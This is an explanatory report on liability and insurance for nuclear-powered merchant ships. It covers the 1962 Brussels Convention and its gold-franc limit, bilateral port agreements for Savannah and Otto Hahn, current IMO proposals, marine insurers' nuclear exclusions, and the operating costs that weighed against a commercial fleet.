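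Nuclear damage means death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Other losses count only if the law of the court hearing the case includes them. The scallop fishermen of Mutsu Bay, for example, feared that a mere rumour would ruin their sales. If a foreign ship had caused such a scare, their right to compensation would have depended on national law.

The second main rule is channelling, which puts all the liability on the nuclear ship's operator. If an oil tanker carelessly rammed a nuclear ship in harbour and broke open its reactor, the operator would have to pay for the radiation damage and the tanker's owner would pay nothing. Without this rule, the owner of every ordinary ship would have needed insurance against hitting a nuclear one. Channelling also protects the company that built the reactor. The operator can recover money from somebody else only if that person caused the accident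 deliberately, raised the wreck without permission, or agreed in a contract to bear the loss.

The reactor builders, who were mostly American, still worried that a country might leave the convention and expose them to lawsuits. The convention therefore continues to apply to a ship for up to 25 years after it was licensed, even if its flag state has withdrawn.

Lawyers in the Soviet bloc criticised these principles for serving the nuclear industry more than its victims, and argued that states should be responsible. They had a point about suppliers, since a manufacturer whose faulty valve caused an accident might pay nothing. But channelling also helped victims, because they could identify a single defendant from the ship's licence and did not have to work out which of a dozen companies had made the mistake.

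In exchange for accepting strict liability, the operator had its liability capped at 1,500 million gold francs per accident. The cap applies even if the operator was at fault, which made it firmer than the one in the 1957 convention. It excludes interest and legal costs. An operator who runs a ship without a licence has unlimited liability.

The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security, but the licensing state decides how much. If that is not enough to pay the claims, the licensing state must pay the rest, up to the limit. For example, if a government required $10 million of insurance and an accident caused $60 million of damage, the government would owe $50 million. A port state could rely on this indemnity more than on the operator, because a single-ship company might have few assets besides the damaged ship. The convention provides no compensation for damage above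 the limit.

Claimants generally have ten years from the accident to sue. A country can allow longer if the licensing state's insurance or indemnity lasts longer, and it can require people to sue within three years of learning about their injury. Leukaemia can appear within a few years of exposure to radiation, but many other cancers take more than a decade, so some victims would lose their claims under the ten-year limit before they fell ill. When fuel has been lost at sea, no claim can succeed more than 20 years after the loss. If a wreck began to leak after 25 years, probably nobody would be liable under the convention.

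Victims can sue in the licensing state or in the country where they suffered the damage. This is more generous than the Paris and Vienna conventions, which generally send all claims to the country where the reactor stands. Most delegations at Rijeka came from countries that expected to receive nuclear ships without owning any, and they wanted their citizens to be able to sue at home. Other member states must enforce the judgment without rehearing the case, unless the claimant won by fraud or the operator had no fair chance to present a defence.

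If claims seem likely to exceed the limit, a court in the flag state can order the operator or the government to put up the full 1,500 million francs as a fund, and only that court can then divide it. A fisherman in Rotterdam with a claim involving a German ship could therefore win his case in the Netherlands but still depend on a German court to decide his share of the fund.

### What 1,500 million gold francs is worth

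The franc in the convention is a unit of account, defined as 65.5 milligrams of gold that is 90% pure. Nobody ever spent it. Treaty drafters used it because they expected gold to hold its value better than paper money. The calculation is:

- 1,500,000,000 × 0.0655 grams = 98.25 tonnes of 90% gold
- 98.25 × 0.9 = 88.4 tonnes of pure gold, or about 2.84 million troy ounces
- 2.84 million ounces × $35, the official price in 1962 = about $100 million

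The convention converts francs into national currency at their gold value "at the date of payment". This was safe in 1962, because governments had kept the official price of gold at $35 an ounce since 1934. After the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, the market price rose far above the official one. Each $1,000 in the price of an ounce adds about $2.84 billion to the liability limit. At $4,000 an ounce, a level gold first passed in October 2025, the limit is $11.4 billion. If the drafters had written $100 million and adjusted it for American consumer prices, the limit would now be about $1.1 billion.

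A court might not accept the larger figure. The Warsaw Convention on air transport used the same gold franc, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court let an airline convert its liability at the last official gold price, $42.22 an ounce. By that method, the limit for a nuclear ship would be about $120 million. The wording of the Brussels Convention points more clearly to the market price, but both readings are plausible. Insurers could not price a policy when the two limits differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

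### Why the convention never took effect

The Brussels conference adopted the convention with the votes of only 28 of the 50 participating countries, a narrow margin for a treaty that needed wide support. Ten countries voted against it, and eight delegations were absent. According to Handrlica, the opponents included the United States and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear vessels in operation. *Responsabilité civile des exploitants de navires nucléaires*, a French Senate report (Chevalier, 1965), records that the two countries abstained. Handrlica's account fits the count better, because the count leaves room for only four abstentions and the Scandinavian countries account for most of those.

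In both accounts, the main dispute was about warships. Most nuclear vessels were submarines, and many more were coming. Britain led a group of Asian, Latin American and West European delegations that wanted the treaty to cover warships, since a leaking submarine would harm a harbour as much as a leaking cargo ship. The United States and the Soviet Union objected strongly. Opponents argued that an accident to a warship was a matter between states, that a treaty covering nuclear warships would appear to legitimise them, and that governments could not submit their navies to foreign courts. Britain's side won, but as a concession the convention bars anyone from seizing a warship and gives foreign courts no jurisdiction over one. This did not satisfy either superpower, and in 1971 Higson still thought the inclusion of warships was a major reason the leading maritime nations had not ratified the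 convention.

The limit also reduced support for the treaty. The American delegation wanted a high limit regardless of what insurers could offer. The Scandinavian countries, the Soviet Union and Liberia wanted one that the insurance market could cover without government guarantees. Liberia had an obvious reason, since it ran one of the world's largest ship registers for foreign owners and the convention would have made its treasury guarantee compensation for accidents involving any of their nuclear ships. The final limit was nearly seven times the highest sum in the Paris Convention, and for at least a decade it exceeded the total cover insurers could provide. Governments that ratified would therefore have had to pay part of the compensation themselves if one of their ships had an accident that reached the limit. Some governments had the opposite complaint. By 1971, according to Higson, Norway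 apparently rejected any limit on the operator's liability.

Fourteen states signed the convention when the conference closed, according to the text published by the American Society of International Law, *Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships* (1963). None of them had a nuclear merchant ship. The Netherlands, West Germany and Lebanon signed later. The entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships*, lists ratifications by Portugal, the Netherlands and Lebanon, and accessions by Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria. Belgium was campaigning for ratification in 1971 but never ratified the convention itself.

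The convention needed only two ratifications to take effect, but one had to come from a licensing state, a country with a nuclear ship under its flag. Portugal had ratified by July 1968, so West Germany's ratification would then have brought the treaty into force. German delegates at Hamburg in 1971 expected their government to sign soon, despite some misgivings. Officials were still working through legal loopholes and conflicts with national law. West Germany signed in October 1974 but had not ratified when *Otto Hahn*'s reactor shut down in 1979. The German delegates had also expected Japan to act because of *Mutsu*, but Japan never signed.

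On a plain reading, having a nuclear navy would also have met the condition, because the convention defines a nuclear ship as any ship with a nuclear power plant. Britain commissioned its first nuclear submarine in 1963, a year after leading the campaign to include warships. It could have brought the treaty into force at any time after Portugal ratified it in July 1968, but it never signed.

### Whether bilateral agreements were enough

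Handrlica gives another reason for the lack of ratifications. Countries with nuclear ships could get into foreign ports through agreements with individual governments, and they did not think they also needed the convention. A good deal of evidence supports this, because much of the convention was in use even though it was not in force. The agreements for *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* adopted its main principles. The Netherlands went further in 1973 and passed a law extending the rules to nuclear ships from countries outside the convention.

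A port state could even get better terms by negotiating alone. France expected *Savannah* at Le Havre in January 1966 and hurried a liability law through parliament before the visit. Chevalier's committee recommended it in October 1965. The law set a limit of 500 million French francs, about equal to the Brussels limit of $100 million, and gave victims 15 years to sue instead of ten. It also let the government turn away any nuclear ship whose operator and flag state would not provide guarantees at least as good. But the United States was offering $500 million for *Savannah*, and Chevalier thought it obvious that the Franco-American agreement would use the larger figure.

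The speed left some questions unresolved. An operator's liability began when it took charge of the fuel, and a deputy asked the public works minister to define exactly when that was. The minister referred him to the Larousse dictionary. Chevalier noted that this would help little, especially since maritime contracts were often written in English.

The main sums were as follows. The dollar figures use the exchange rates of the time.

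| Arrangement | Limit | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, land reactors (1960) | 15 million units of account, at most | 15 million |
| Brussels Convention, nuclear ships (1962) | 1,500 million gold francs | 100 million |
| Vienna Convention, land reactors (1963) | No lower than 5 million gold dollars | 5 million |
| French law on nuclear ships (1965) | 500 million French francs | 100 million |
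| American guarantee for *Savannah* | 500 million dollars | 500 million |
| *Otto Hahn* agreement with the Netherlands (1968) | 400 million marks | 100 million |
| *Otto Hahn* agreement with Liberia (1970) | 400 million marks | 109 million |

Handrlica calls the German figure rather high and notes that it exceeded the Brussels limit, but in 1968 it did so by less than 1%. The mark had risen against the dollar by the time of the Liberian agreement, which accounts for the rest of the difference. West Germany was in effect offering the treaty's sum outside the treaty. *Savannah*'s $500 million was the exceptional figure. It came from American domestic law, which Congress had extended to this one ship, and Higson did not expect Congress to do the same for later ones.

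Bilateral agreements worked for two government-backed ships but would have worked less well for a fleet, partly because a fleet would have needed so many of them. If five countries had licensed nuclear ships and wanted access to thirty others, they would have needed 150 agreements, compared with 35 ratifications of a single treaty. Shipowners could not count on all those governments to negotiate at the same speed, and the Dutch agreement took nearly two and a half years to enter into force.

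Each agreement also bound only the two governments that signed it. An accident in Rotterdam could have contaminated nearby Belgium, which was not a party to the Dutch-German agreement. Similarly, the owner of a Greek tanker that struck *Otto Hahn* near Rotterdam might have been protected from nuclear claims in Dutch courts but still faced them in a third country whose law had no channelling rule. These gaps mattered little while *Otto Hahn* was the only nuclear merchant ship operating in Western waters, but each additional ship would have made them more serious.

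The German government evidently saw the limits of bilateral agreements, since its delegates still wanted the convention in force. The lack of a treaty was therefore a handicap for any commercial fleet, though it did not stop determined governments from sending *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* abroad. Handrlica also argues that cause and effect ran partly the other way, because governments had little reason to finish a treaty for ships that had not proved commercially attractive.

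### Proposals to replace the treaty in 2025 and 2026

IACS still lists channelling, jurisdiction and compensation among the unresolved questions for reactors on ships. IUMI's *Nuclear Propulsion* (2026), a policy paper from the international association of marine insurers, adds that none of the current maritime liability conventions was designed for nuclear merchant ships. Paul Jennings, managing director of the marine insurer NorthStandard, has called for a civil liability convention under IMO, according to World Nuclear News' *UK should lead on maritime nuclear power, paper says*. Insurers have an interest in a treaty that caps what they might pay, but they are also well placed to know what they could cover without one.

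IMO's Legal Committee came to the subject through a study, begun in March 2025, of who should pay for accidents involving new ship fuels such as ammonia and hydrogen. In January 2026, eleven governments, including France, South Korea and the Netherlands, reported on the study in a paper submitted to the committee (IMO, 2026). Their co-sponsors included the P&I clubs and the CMI, the association that had produced the Rijeka Draft 67 years earlier. The sponsors concluded that the risks of nuclear fuel were so different from those of the other fuels, partly because radioactivity can last so long, that the committee should consider a separate project on a civil liability regime for it.

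The committee's decision in April was less definite. It renamed the existing project so that it could lead to a new regime or to amendments of existing conventions, according to *IMO LEG 114* (2026) by the shipowners' association BIMCO. The *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, says that the project now covers "technologies" as well as fuels, which leaves room for nuclear propulsion. Delegates did not discuss nuclear propulsion in any depth. They passed the whole subject to a group that works by correspondence between sessions and has more urgent questions to answer, such as whether the existing rules for oil spills cover biofuel blends.

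A working group of the Nuclear Energy Maritime Organization, an industry association, is drafting a liability convention "in the context of the 1962 Brussels Convention", according to Menzies (2025). The IAEA's ATLAS project also covers liability, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. ATLAS began in Washington in late August with a statement of support from 26 countries (World Nuclear News, *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative*, 2026). Signing such a statement commits a government to much less than guaranteeing another country's losses would.

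Governments could in principle revive the 1962 convention instead of writing a new one. South Korea signed it that year and has shipbuilders working on nuclear designs. If it licensed a ship and ratified, the convention would take effect three months later. But its government would have to guarantee a sum that might be either $120 million or over $11 billion, depending on how a court valued gold. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires at least €700 million of cover for most land reactors. A new treaty would need at least a limit set in an ordinary unit of account rather than gold, and its drafters would have to decide again whether to include warships.

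Governments are unlikely to finish a liability treaty for nuclear merchant ships soon. IMO's convention on hazardous cargoes dates from 1996 and needed a substantial revision in 2010. Four more countries ratified the revised version in April 2026, and BIMCO expects it to enter into force in November 2027, 31 years after the original. Some shipping companies hope to move much faster. K&L Gates reports that the US Maritime Administration and Core Power signed a partnership in August 2026 that aims to begin building nuclear merchant ships in 2028. Unless governments agree on a treaty unusually quickly, those ships will need the same kind of port-by-port agreements that *Savannah* did.

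## Why insurers covered only a small part of the risk

West Germany's port agreement with the Netherlands allowed for claims of up to 400 million marks after an accident on *Otto Hahn*. The ship's operator, a government-controlled research company, could not have paid that from its own funds. An ordinary shipowner would have bought insurance, but for *Otto Hahn* private insurers accepted less than 2% of the 400 million marks in any one year. Almost all marine policies today exclude reactor accidents.

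### Ordinary ship insurance

Scandinavian insurers sell hull cover on standard terms called the Nordic Plan. The insurer pays for damage from any cause the policy doesn't exclude, and has to prove that an exclusion applies. Cefor (2024), the association of Nordic marine insurers, lists war, insolvency and nuclear radiation among the exclusions.

According to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *IG Sustainability Report 2024* (2024), its 12 member clubs are non-profit and compete to provide shipowners' liability insurance. They also share one another's large claims and jointly buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Corrigan (2025), in *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, gives the layers for the current year:

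| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | The clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers, under a joint contract |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Outside reinsurers, under a second joint contract |

If a ship caused $500 million of damage, its own club would pay $10 million, the clubs together would pay $90 million, and reinsurers would pay most of the remaining $400 million. If the damage exceeded $3.35 billion, the clubs would have to ask their members for extra money.

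Shipowners pay for this reinsurance at a rate that depends on the type of ship, multiplied by its size in gross tons, a measure of internal volume. The rate for container ships is about $1.02 per gross ton. A ship that carries 15,000 standard containers is roughly 150,000 gross tons, so its owner pays about $154,000 a year for a share in more than $3 billion of cover. The price is low because thousands of ships share the cost and very few cause a loss that large.

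### The nuclear exclusion

None of this cover applies to a reactor accident. The London P&I Club's *Class 5 P&I Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* (2026) exclude any liability resulting directly or indirectly from "contamination by radioactivity from any nuclear fuel". They also exclude the toxic, explosive and other hazardous properties of any reactor, so the club would not pay for a reactor explosion that released no radiation. Hull and cargo insurers use almost the same wording, taken from the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Radioactive Contamination, Chemical, Biological, Bio-Chemical and Electromagnetic Weapons Exclusion Clause* (2003). An older English hull clause excluded only nuclear weapons, but Cefor's *Clause 26* notes that in practice all marine policies now add a broader radioactive contamination clause.

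Gard, a large Norwegian P&I club, explains in its commentary on *Rule 73* that the fuel exclusion is aimed mainly at nuclear-powered ships. The clubs and their reinsurers decided that covering nuclear risks as fully as others would be "contrary to the principles of mutuality". Members agree to pay for one another's losses because their ships pose broadly similar risks. An owner of grain carriers would have little reason to help pay for a reactor accident on someone else's ship.

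The exclusion also affects ships that have no reactor. Gard would not pay for radiation damage if a member's ship collided with a nuclear ship, or if fallout contaminated a member's ship at a nearby berth. The channelling rule in the Brussels Convention would have protected the member in the collision, but the convention never took effect. In a country with no similar law, the owner of an ordinary tanker could face a large, uninsured radiation claim. Shipowners who used a harbour had a financial reason to object to a nuclear ship there, even if they thought an accident very unlikely.

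The exclusion does less harm for nuclear cargo. *Insurance for the Transport of Nuclear Material* (Stewart, 2024) notes that the nuclear liability conventions free the clubs' members from nuclear liability. If a ship carries spent fuel from a power station, the operator of a nuclear plant on land is normally liable for an accident, so the shipowner has little need for nuclear cover. On a nuclear-powered ship, the same principle puts the liability on whoever runs the ship, because they also run the reactor.

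Operators of reactors on land get their cover from nuclear insurance pools, in which many insurers each commit a fixed amount to nuclear risks in one country. Each insurer then knows the most it can lose, provided its other policies don't also pay for the same accident. Otherwise, one meltdown could produce claims on thousands of house, car and factory policies at once. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion* (2025) is a model clause that keeps reactors, and anything else the local pool insures, out of ordinary policies. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, other countries modelled their pools on the British one. National pools suit a reactor that stays in one country under one set of laws, but a ship carries its reactor between countries with different laws.

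A P&I club could choose to cover a reactor. The London P&I Club's rules, for example, allow it to offer special cover for excluded risks on whatever terms it chooses. But Gard says its own exclusion follows the wording of the clubs' sharing agreement and their joint reinsurance, so a club that covered a reactor on its own could not pass any of the loss to the other clubs or to those reinsurers. The few companies that sell reinsurance at this scale therefore restrict nuclear cover more than the clubs do, and IUMI attributes the exclusions to these companies' worldwide reluctance to take on nuclear risk.

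### *Otto Hahn*: a small policy and a large state guarantee

*Otto Hahn* had private nuclear liability insurance. Higson reported in 1971 that the insurers would pay at most 5.7 million marks for claims arising in any one year and 14.7 million marks over the life of the policy. Under German law the federal government had to pay anything above that, up to 500 million marks. The policy covered liability under the port agreements as well as ordinary legal liability. It also protected the companies that planned, installed, maintained and repaired the ship's equipment.

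Suppose that an accident in a foreign port had caused 100 million marks of damage:

- The private insurers would have paid 5.7 million marks, or 5.7%.
- The German government would have paid the other 94.3 million marks.

If the same thing had happened in each of the next two years, the insurers would have paid another 5.7 million marks and then only 3.3 million, because that would have brought them to their total limit of 14.7 million. The government would have paid the rest. In an accident that cost the full 500 million marks, the insurers' share would have been just over 1%.

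The small policy on *Otto Hahn* doesn't prove that insurers refused to offer more. Its 5.7 million marks of cover was worth about $1.6 million at the time. American insurers had offered $60 million of liability cover for a single power station since 1957, so the world's insurers could have raised much more than the ship had. They may have thought a ship was riskier than a power station. The German government may also have seen little point in asking for more, since it controlled the operator and would have paid premiums to cover a loss it had already agreed to bear. The policy is therefore better evidence that the ship depended on the state than of how much cover insurers would have sold to a commercial owner.

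### The Price-Anderson Act and *Savannah*

The United States had already faced this problem with power stations. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover, a very large sum for the time, but reactor manufacturers and electricity companies feared that an accident could cost far more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available private insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and capped liability for one accident at the total, $560 million.

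The act did not originally apply to ships. In 1958 Congress amended it to cover one ship, *Savannah*, by name. The Atomic Energy Commission could then promise up to $500 million to protect anyone involved in designing, building, running or repairing the ship, and could decide how much private insurance to require. The promise also covered accidents abroad; otherwise it would have done little to persuade foreign ports to admit the ship.

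Congress later moved most of the cost of the scheme for power stations from the government to the industry. The scheme now has two tiers (Rispoli, 2026, *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*). The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the second tier requires the operator of every large power reactor in the country to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion.

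This second tier depends on a large industry. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, so each operator's contribution is a small part of the total. If the owners of all four nuclear merchant ships had contributed at the same rate, they would have raised about $660 million. Shipowners could not have insured one another this way until there were dozens of nuclear ships, and few owners would have ordered one without insurance.

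### Why a clean record did not open the market

*Savannah* had an excellent record under its limited conventional insurance, and nobody filed a claim for nuclear damage. Higson thought this record and the premiums from five years of commercial service looked favourable to anyone considering insuring later ships.

*Savannah*'s eight years of service gave insurers evidence about ordinary claims, since the ship docked, loaded and sailed without unusual numbers of collisions or injuries. But insurers learned almost nothing from this record about the chance of a serious reactor accident, because such accidents should be so rare that even a fairly dangerous ship would probably avoid one for that long.

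At the usual 95% confidence level, *Savannah*'s eight years without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 31% a year. A ship with a 31% chance of an accident each year would still have about a 5% chance of getting through eight years safely (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing in the same way that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 ship-years without an accident. The four nuclear merchant ships together accumulated fewer than 50. The fleet of 280 that the Japanese committee forecast would have reached 3,000 in 11 years.

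Insurers don't have to rely only on past accidents, because engineers can estimate how often each pump, valve and pipe will fail and calculate how often several failures would combine to damage the reactor. But the first large American study of this kind, which dealt with power stations, appeared in 1975, after *Savannah* had left service. Navies had far more experience with reactors at sea, but they kept many of the details secret and bought no commercial insurance. The safety work on merchant ships was not especially reassuring either. Higson complained that the discussion of safety at Hamburg showed "a disappointing lack of critical maturity", and that speakers said almost nothing about how well the proposed emergency cooling systems would perform.

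Insurers also learned little about pricing from *Savannah*, because the government had taken the largest part of the risk. No private insurer had to decide what premium would justify a possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Pricing a rare and very large loss

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected cost, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance of happening in a year. Small accidents are easy to price this way because insurers have seen enough of them to know roughly how often they happen and how much they cost. If one ship in 50 damages a pier each year and the average repair costs $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000 per ship per year.

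Now suppose that a reactor accident in a large port would cost $10 billion. This figure is only an illustration. Suppose also that experts cannot narrow the yearly chance further than somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000:

- $10 billion × 1/100,000 = $100,000 a year
- $10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million a year

At the lower figure, nuclear cover would cost less than the $154,000 that the owner of a large container ship now pays towards the clubs' reinsurance. At the higher one, it would cost 65 times as much. An insurer that charges too little may not discover its mistake until the accident happens, so a cautious one will charge near the top of the range. If the shipowner believes the lower figure, the two will not agree on a price.

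The insurer also needs enough money to pay the claim. Even if everyone agreed on the lower estimate, the accident could happen next year, when the insurer might have collected only $100,000 in premiums towards a $10 billion claim. Investors would have to put the $10 billion at risk. If they wanted an extra 5% a year in return, the charge would be $500 million a year, or 5,000 times the expected cost of accidents.

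Insurers normally avoid such charges by using the same capital to support many unrelated risks. A Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the same capital can cover both. If $10 billion supported 100 unrelated risks of this size, each would bear only $5 million of the yearly charge.

Nuclear ships would provide less of this benefit, because their losses could be connected. A fleet would probably use one or two reactor designs, so a fault in one ship might exist in all of them. A single accident could also lead to claims from the crew, the port, neighbouring ships, cargo owners and businesses throughout a city. An insurer with a small share in each of those policies could face a large combined loss. The loss in this example is also about three times the $3.35 billion limit of the P&I clubs' current reinsurance.

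A liability limit makes the risk much easier to insure. With a limit of $500 million, the expected cost in the example would fall to between $5,000 and $500,000 a year. The high estimate would still be 100 times the low one, but an insurer could survive being wrong, and an owner could afford a premium based on the high estimate. The limit would not reduce the damage from an accident, so a government or the victims would have to bear any loss above $500 million.

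### What insurers want now

Insurers today mostly ask for a limit of this kind, together with clearer law and safety rules. In *Nuclear propulsion for commercial shipping*, the international law firm Reed Smith warns that if an insurer did accept a potentially unlimited risk, the price would be prohibitive. In a February 2025 paper, Core Power, Lloyd's Register and the P&I club NorthStandard considered it "highly unlikely" that insurers could cover nuclear liabilities at competitive rates until safety regulations were in place and liability was clearer, World Nuclear News reported.

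Safety rules, such as those Lloyd's Register approved in November 2026, have progressed more than a liability treaty. Lloyd's List's *Governments would have to foot the bill for nuclear shipping* reports that delegates at Core Power's conference in June heard that a treaty could take decades.

Some insurers hope that new reactors will reduce the possible loss enough to make it insurable. A NorthStandard specialist, writing in Freight News' *Future fuel risks*, expects insurability to depend on the reactor's design, the ship's trading pattern and the size of its emergency planning zone. The article says this zone is usually no larger than the ship for modern small reactors. Riviera's *Regulatory limbo threatens maritime fuel source whose time has come* calls "walk-away safe" designs a key requirement for commercial insurance. Such a reactor would shut down and cool itself without electricity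 or human help.

This would address the insurers' main difficulty, because damage to one ship is easier to insure than the evacuation of a city. But regulators will decide how large the zones are, and nobody has yet run one of these reactors on a merchant ship. NorthStandard, which insures about a fifth of the tonnage in the International Group, is also closer to the project than most insurers. In January 2026 it joined a consortium with Rolls-Royce and Lloyd's Register to develop standards for nuclear shipping (Bdaily, *Consortium plots course for nuclear shipping*, 2026). In May 2026, IUMI, which represents marine insurers more broadly, still described conventional cover as generally unavailable and raised concerns about the safety of repairs and dismantling.

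Insurers do sometimes accept new technology quickly. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the P&I clubs have extended their shared cover to autonomous and remotely operated ships, and that Gard now offers remotely operated ships the same scope and limit of cover as crewed ones. These ships are unfamiliar too, but a collision or oil spill costs about the same whether the captain is on board or ashore, so the existing layers of insurance are large enough.

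Private insurers will also cover nuclear risks when they know the most they could lose. In May 2026 the insurer Markel and the broker Willis launched cover for damage to nuclear facilities and for their owners' lost income, according to Intelligent Insurer's *First‑of‑its‑kind nuclear facility launches as data centres fuel reactor revival* (2026). The value of the plant and its output limits such claims, whereas claims from people living around a harbour have no natural limit. Rispoli, who works for an American insurance broker, describes nuclear insurance as specialised and short of capacity, and advises developers of small reactors to approach underwriters early. He writes that regulators and insurers may settle on different amounts of cover for small reactors because the existing rules were meant for large ones.

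Few people in the industry expect private insurers to carry the whole risk of the first ships. Two specialists at the insurer AXA XL told Insurance Day, in *Re/insurers must plan now for nuclear-powered ships*, that cover would have to be "bespoke, extremely high in value and likely supported by governments". Lloyd's List's *How to insure nuclear ships?* reports that Mikal Boe, the head of Core Power, has proposed agreements between pairs of governments and a much larger role for flag states. *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* had a similar arrangement.

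Those two ships belonged to governments or government-controlled companies, which did not need bank loans. A commercial owner usually borrows to buy a ship, and the lender will want it insured, but insurers would like to see such ships in operation first. A state guarantee could solve this problem if a government were willing to give one. In July, Morgan (2026) found in *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews* that classification societies had approved three nuclear concepts since June, but no flag state was prepared to license any of them.

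## Whether cost or refused access ended the ships

Nobody built a commercial fleet after the four nuclear merchant ships, and there are two main explanations. One is cost: a nuclear ship was a more expensive way to move cargo than an oil-fired one. The other is access: ports, liability law and insurers withheld permissions that a trading ship needs. The two explanations predict different things:

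| Question | If cost was the main cause | If refused access was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| How would a nuclear ship do if ports admitted it and a government covered its liability? | It would still lose money | It would come close to paying its way |
| What would a large rise in oil prices do? | Bring orders | Change little until governments changed the rules |
| Where would nuclear ships survive? | Where they do work that oil does badly | Wherever they need no foreign permission |
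| Why would planned orders fail? | Too little demand or too high a price | No indemnity or no port entry |

### What *Savannah* cost to run

*Savannah* is the best test of how a nuclear ship would do once it had access, because the US government covered its nuclear liability and 45 foreign ports admitted it. From 1965 the government chartered it to a shipping company for one dollar a year and bore most of its losses. GAO's *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, published in 1970 by the auditors who work for Congress, gives the accounts. These are yearly averages for the first three years of commercial service:

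| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Voyage expenses, port charges and cargo handling | 3.27 |
| Operating company's overhead and fee | 0.35 |
| Nuclear shore staff | 0.41 |
| Nuclear servicing yard | 1.16 |
| Nuclear crew training | 0.30 |
| Less revenue | −2.57 |
| Net cost to the government | 2.92 |

The government also subsidized comparable oil-fired American ships on the same routes, paying about $0.9 million a year for each. *Savannah* cost about $2 million more than that. The shore staff, the yard and the training account for nearly all the difference.

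*Savannah* was also poorly designed for earning money. It had a crew of 67, compared with 46 to 55 on similar ships, and could carry only about 8,500 tons of cargo. The company left the passenger cabins empty because fares would not have covered the cost of using them. Davis (2019), in *Smorgasbord or Specialty*, adds that nuclear-trained crews cost much more than ordinary ones, and that after the ship's labour disputes it was clear their pay would stay high. Davis sits on the board of the association that supports the ship's preservation, and so is unlikely to have overstated these costs.

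Much of the extra cost came from having only one ship. The servicing yard in Galveston, Texas, cost over $1 million a year even though *Savannah* once stayed away for two years, and officials thought the yard could easily have served ten ships. If ten ships had shared all three nuclear costs, the gap with an oil-fired ship would have fallen from $2 million a year to about $0.3 million. However, the accounts leave out the cost of building *Savannah* and the cost of its nuclear fuel, whereas the owner of an oil-fired ship had to pay for both the ship and its fuel out of revenue.

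Port access explains a fairly small part of the cost gap. The shore staff surveyed harbours, arranged visits and helped negotiate with foreign governments, and their budget also covered standby tugs. They had other safety and technical duties too, but even if the whole $409,000 had gone on port access, removing it would still have left *Savannah* costing about $1.6 million a year more than an oil-fired ship. The Maritime Administration told the auditors that no other operator had shown substantial interest in running the ship, even on such generous terms, though labour trouble was partly to blame.

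Some supporters think *Savannah* stopped operating just too early. Atomic Insights' *Why Did The NS Savannah Fail* (1995), an article by a nuclear advocate, estimates that an oil-fired ship of the same power would have burned about 120 tons a day. Oil rose from about $20 a ton in 1972 to $80 in early 1974. According to the article, this increase would have raised the oil-fired ship's yearly costs by more than *Savannah*'s $2 million disadvantage.

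That calculation assumes 330 days a year at sea. In commercial service *Savannah* sailed about 80,000 miles a year, which takes about 160 days at 21 knots. Over that time the oil-fired ship's extra fuel cost would have been about $1.15 million, a little over half the gap. Nuclear fuel also became much more expensive in the 1970s. Higher oil prices would have made *Savannah* look less wasteful, but they probably would not have made the ship profitable.

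### The British study of 1971

*Savannah*'s accounts cannot show how a fleet would have performed. According to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, the minister Harold Lever told MPs that the British government's Nuclear Ship Study had considered both a single ship and a fleet. The study concluded that nuclear ships would not become competitive in the foreseeable future and would need a continuing operating subsidy as well as development money. The government published the study in April 1971 and accepted its advice not to support a nuclear ship (Hansard, 1971).

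Higson quoted the British study's finding of an "evident and high disparity in cost" and thought it was probably the most detailed analysis available. Other estimates often ignored crew training, shore facilities, indemnities and port restrictions, while the British study allowed for many of these. That makes it more realistic, but it also means that some of the cost in its conclusion came from restricted access.

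The study's weakness was its forecast of oil prices. When officials did the work in 1969, ships' fuel generally cost less than $10 a ton. By 1971 it cost up to about $30, yet the department still expected oil in the 1980s and 1990s to be cheaper, after inflation, than in 1969. In November 1974 a minister told Parliament that the price of oil "obviously justifies re-examination" of nuclear merchant ships and that the department was updating the study (Hansard, 1974), but Britain still did not build one.

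### The container ship that might have paid

Higson described the ship most likely to break even at 1971 oil prices. It would carry about 3,000 standard containers at 30 knots on a long route such as Australia to Europe. A single reactor would deliver 120,000 horsepower to its propellers, compared with about 22,000 on *Savannah*. The reactor would cost around $10 million if the manufacturer was building a series, and its fuel would cost about 0.2 cents per horsepower-hour.

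The fuel saving can be worked out from these figures. Winall and Esleeck (1979), in *Nuclear Maritime Propulsion*, give about half a pound of oil per horsepower per hour for an efficient oil-fired ship, and assume that a container ship spends 70% of the year at sea. A 120,000-horsepower ship would then burn about 640 tons of oil a day:

| Oil price per ton | Oil cost per day | Nuclear fuel cost per day | Saving per year |
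|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6,400 | $5,800 | $0.2 million |
| $17 | $10,900 | $5,800 | $1.3 million |
| $30 | $19,300 | $5,800 | $3.5 million |

Winall and Esleeck put the 1969 price at roughly the middle figure, well above the one Higson reported. At $10 a ton, the saving would take more than 50 years to cover the price of the reactor, compared with about three years at $30, before interest and the other nuclear costs. This is why Higson thought that nuclear power could compete in 1971, but that a return to 1969's low prices would probably make it "totally uneconomic".

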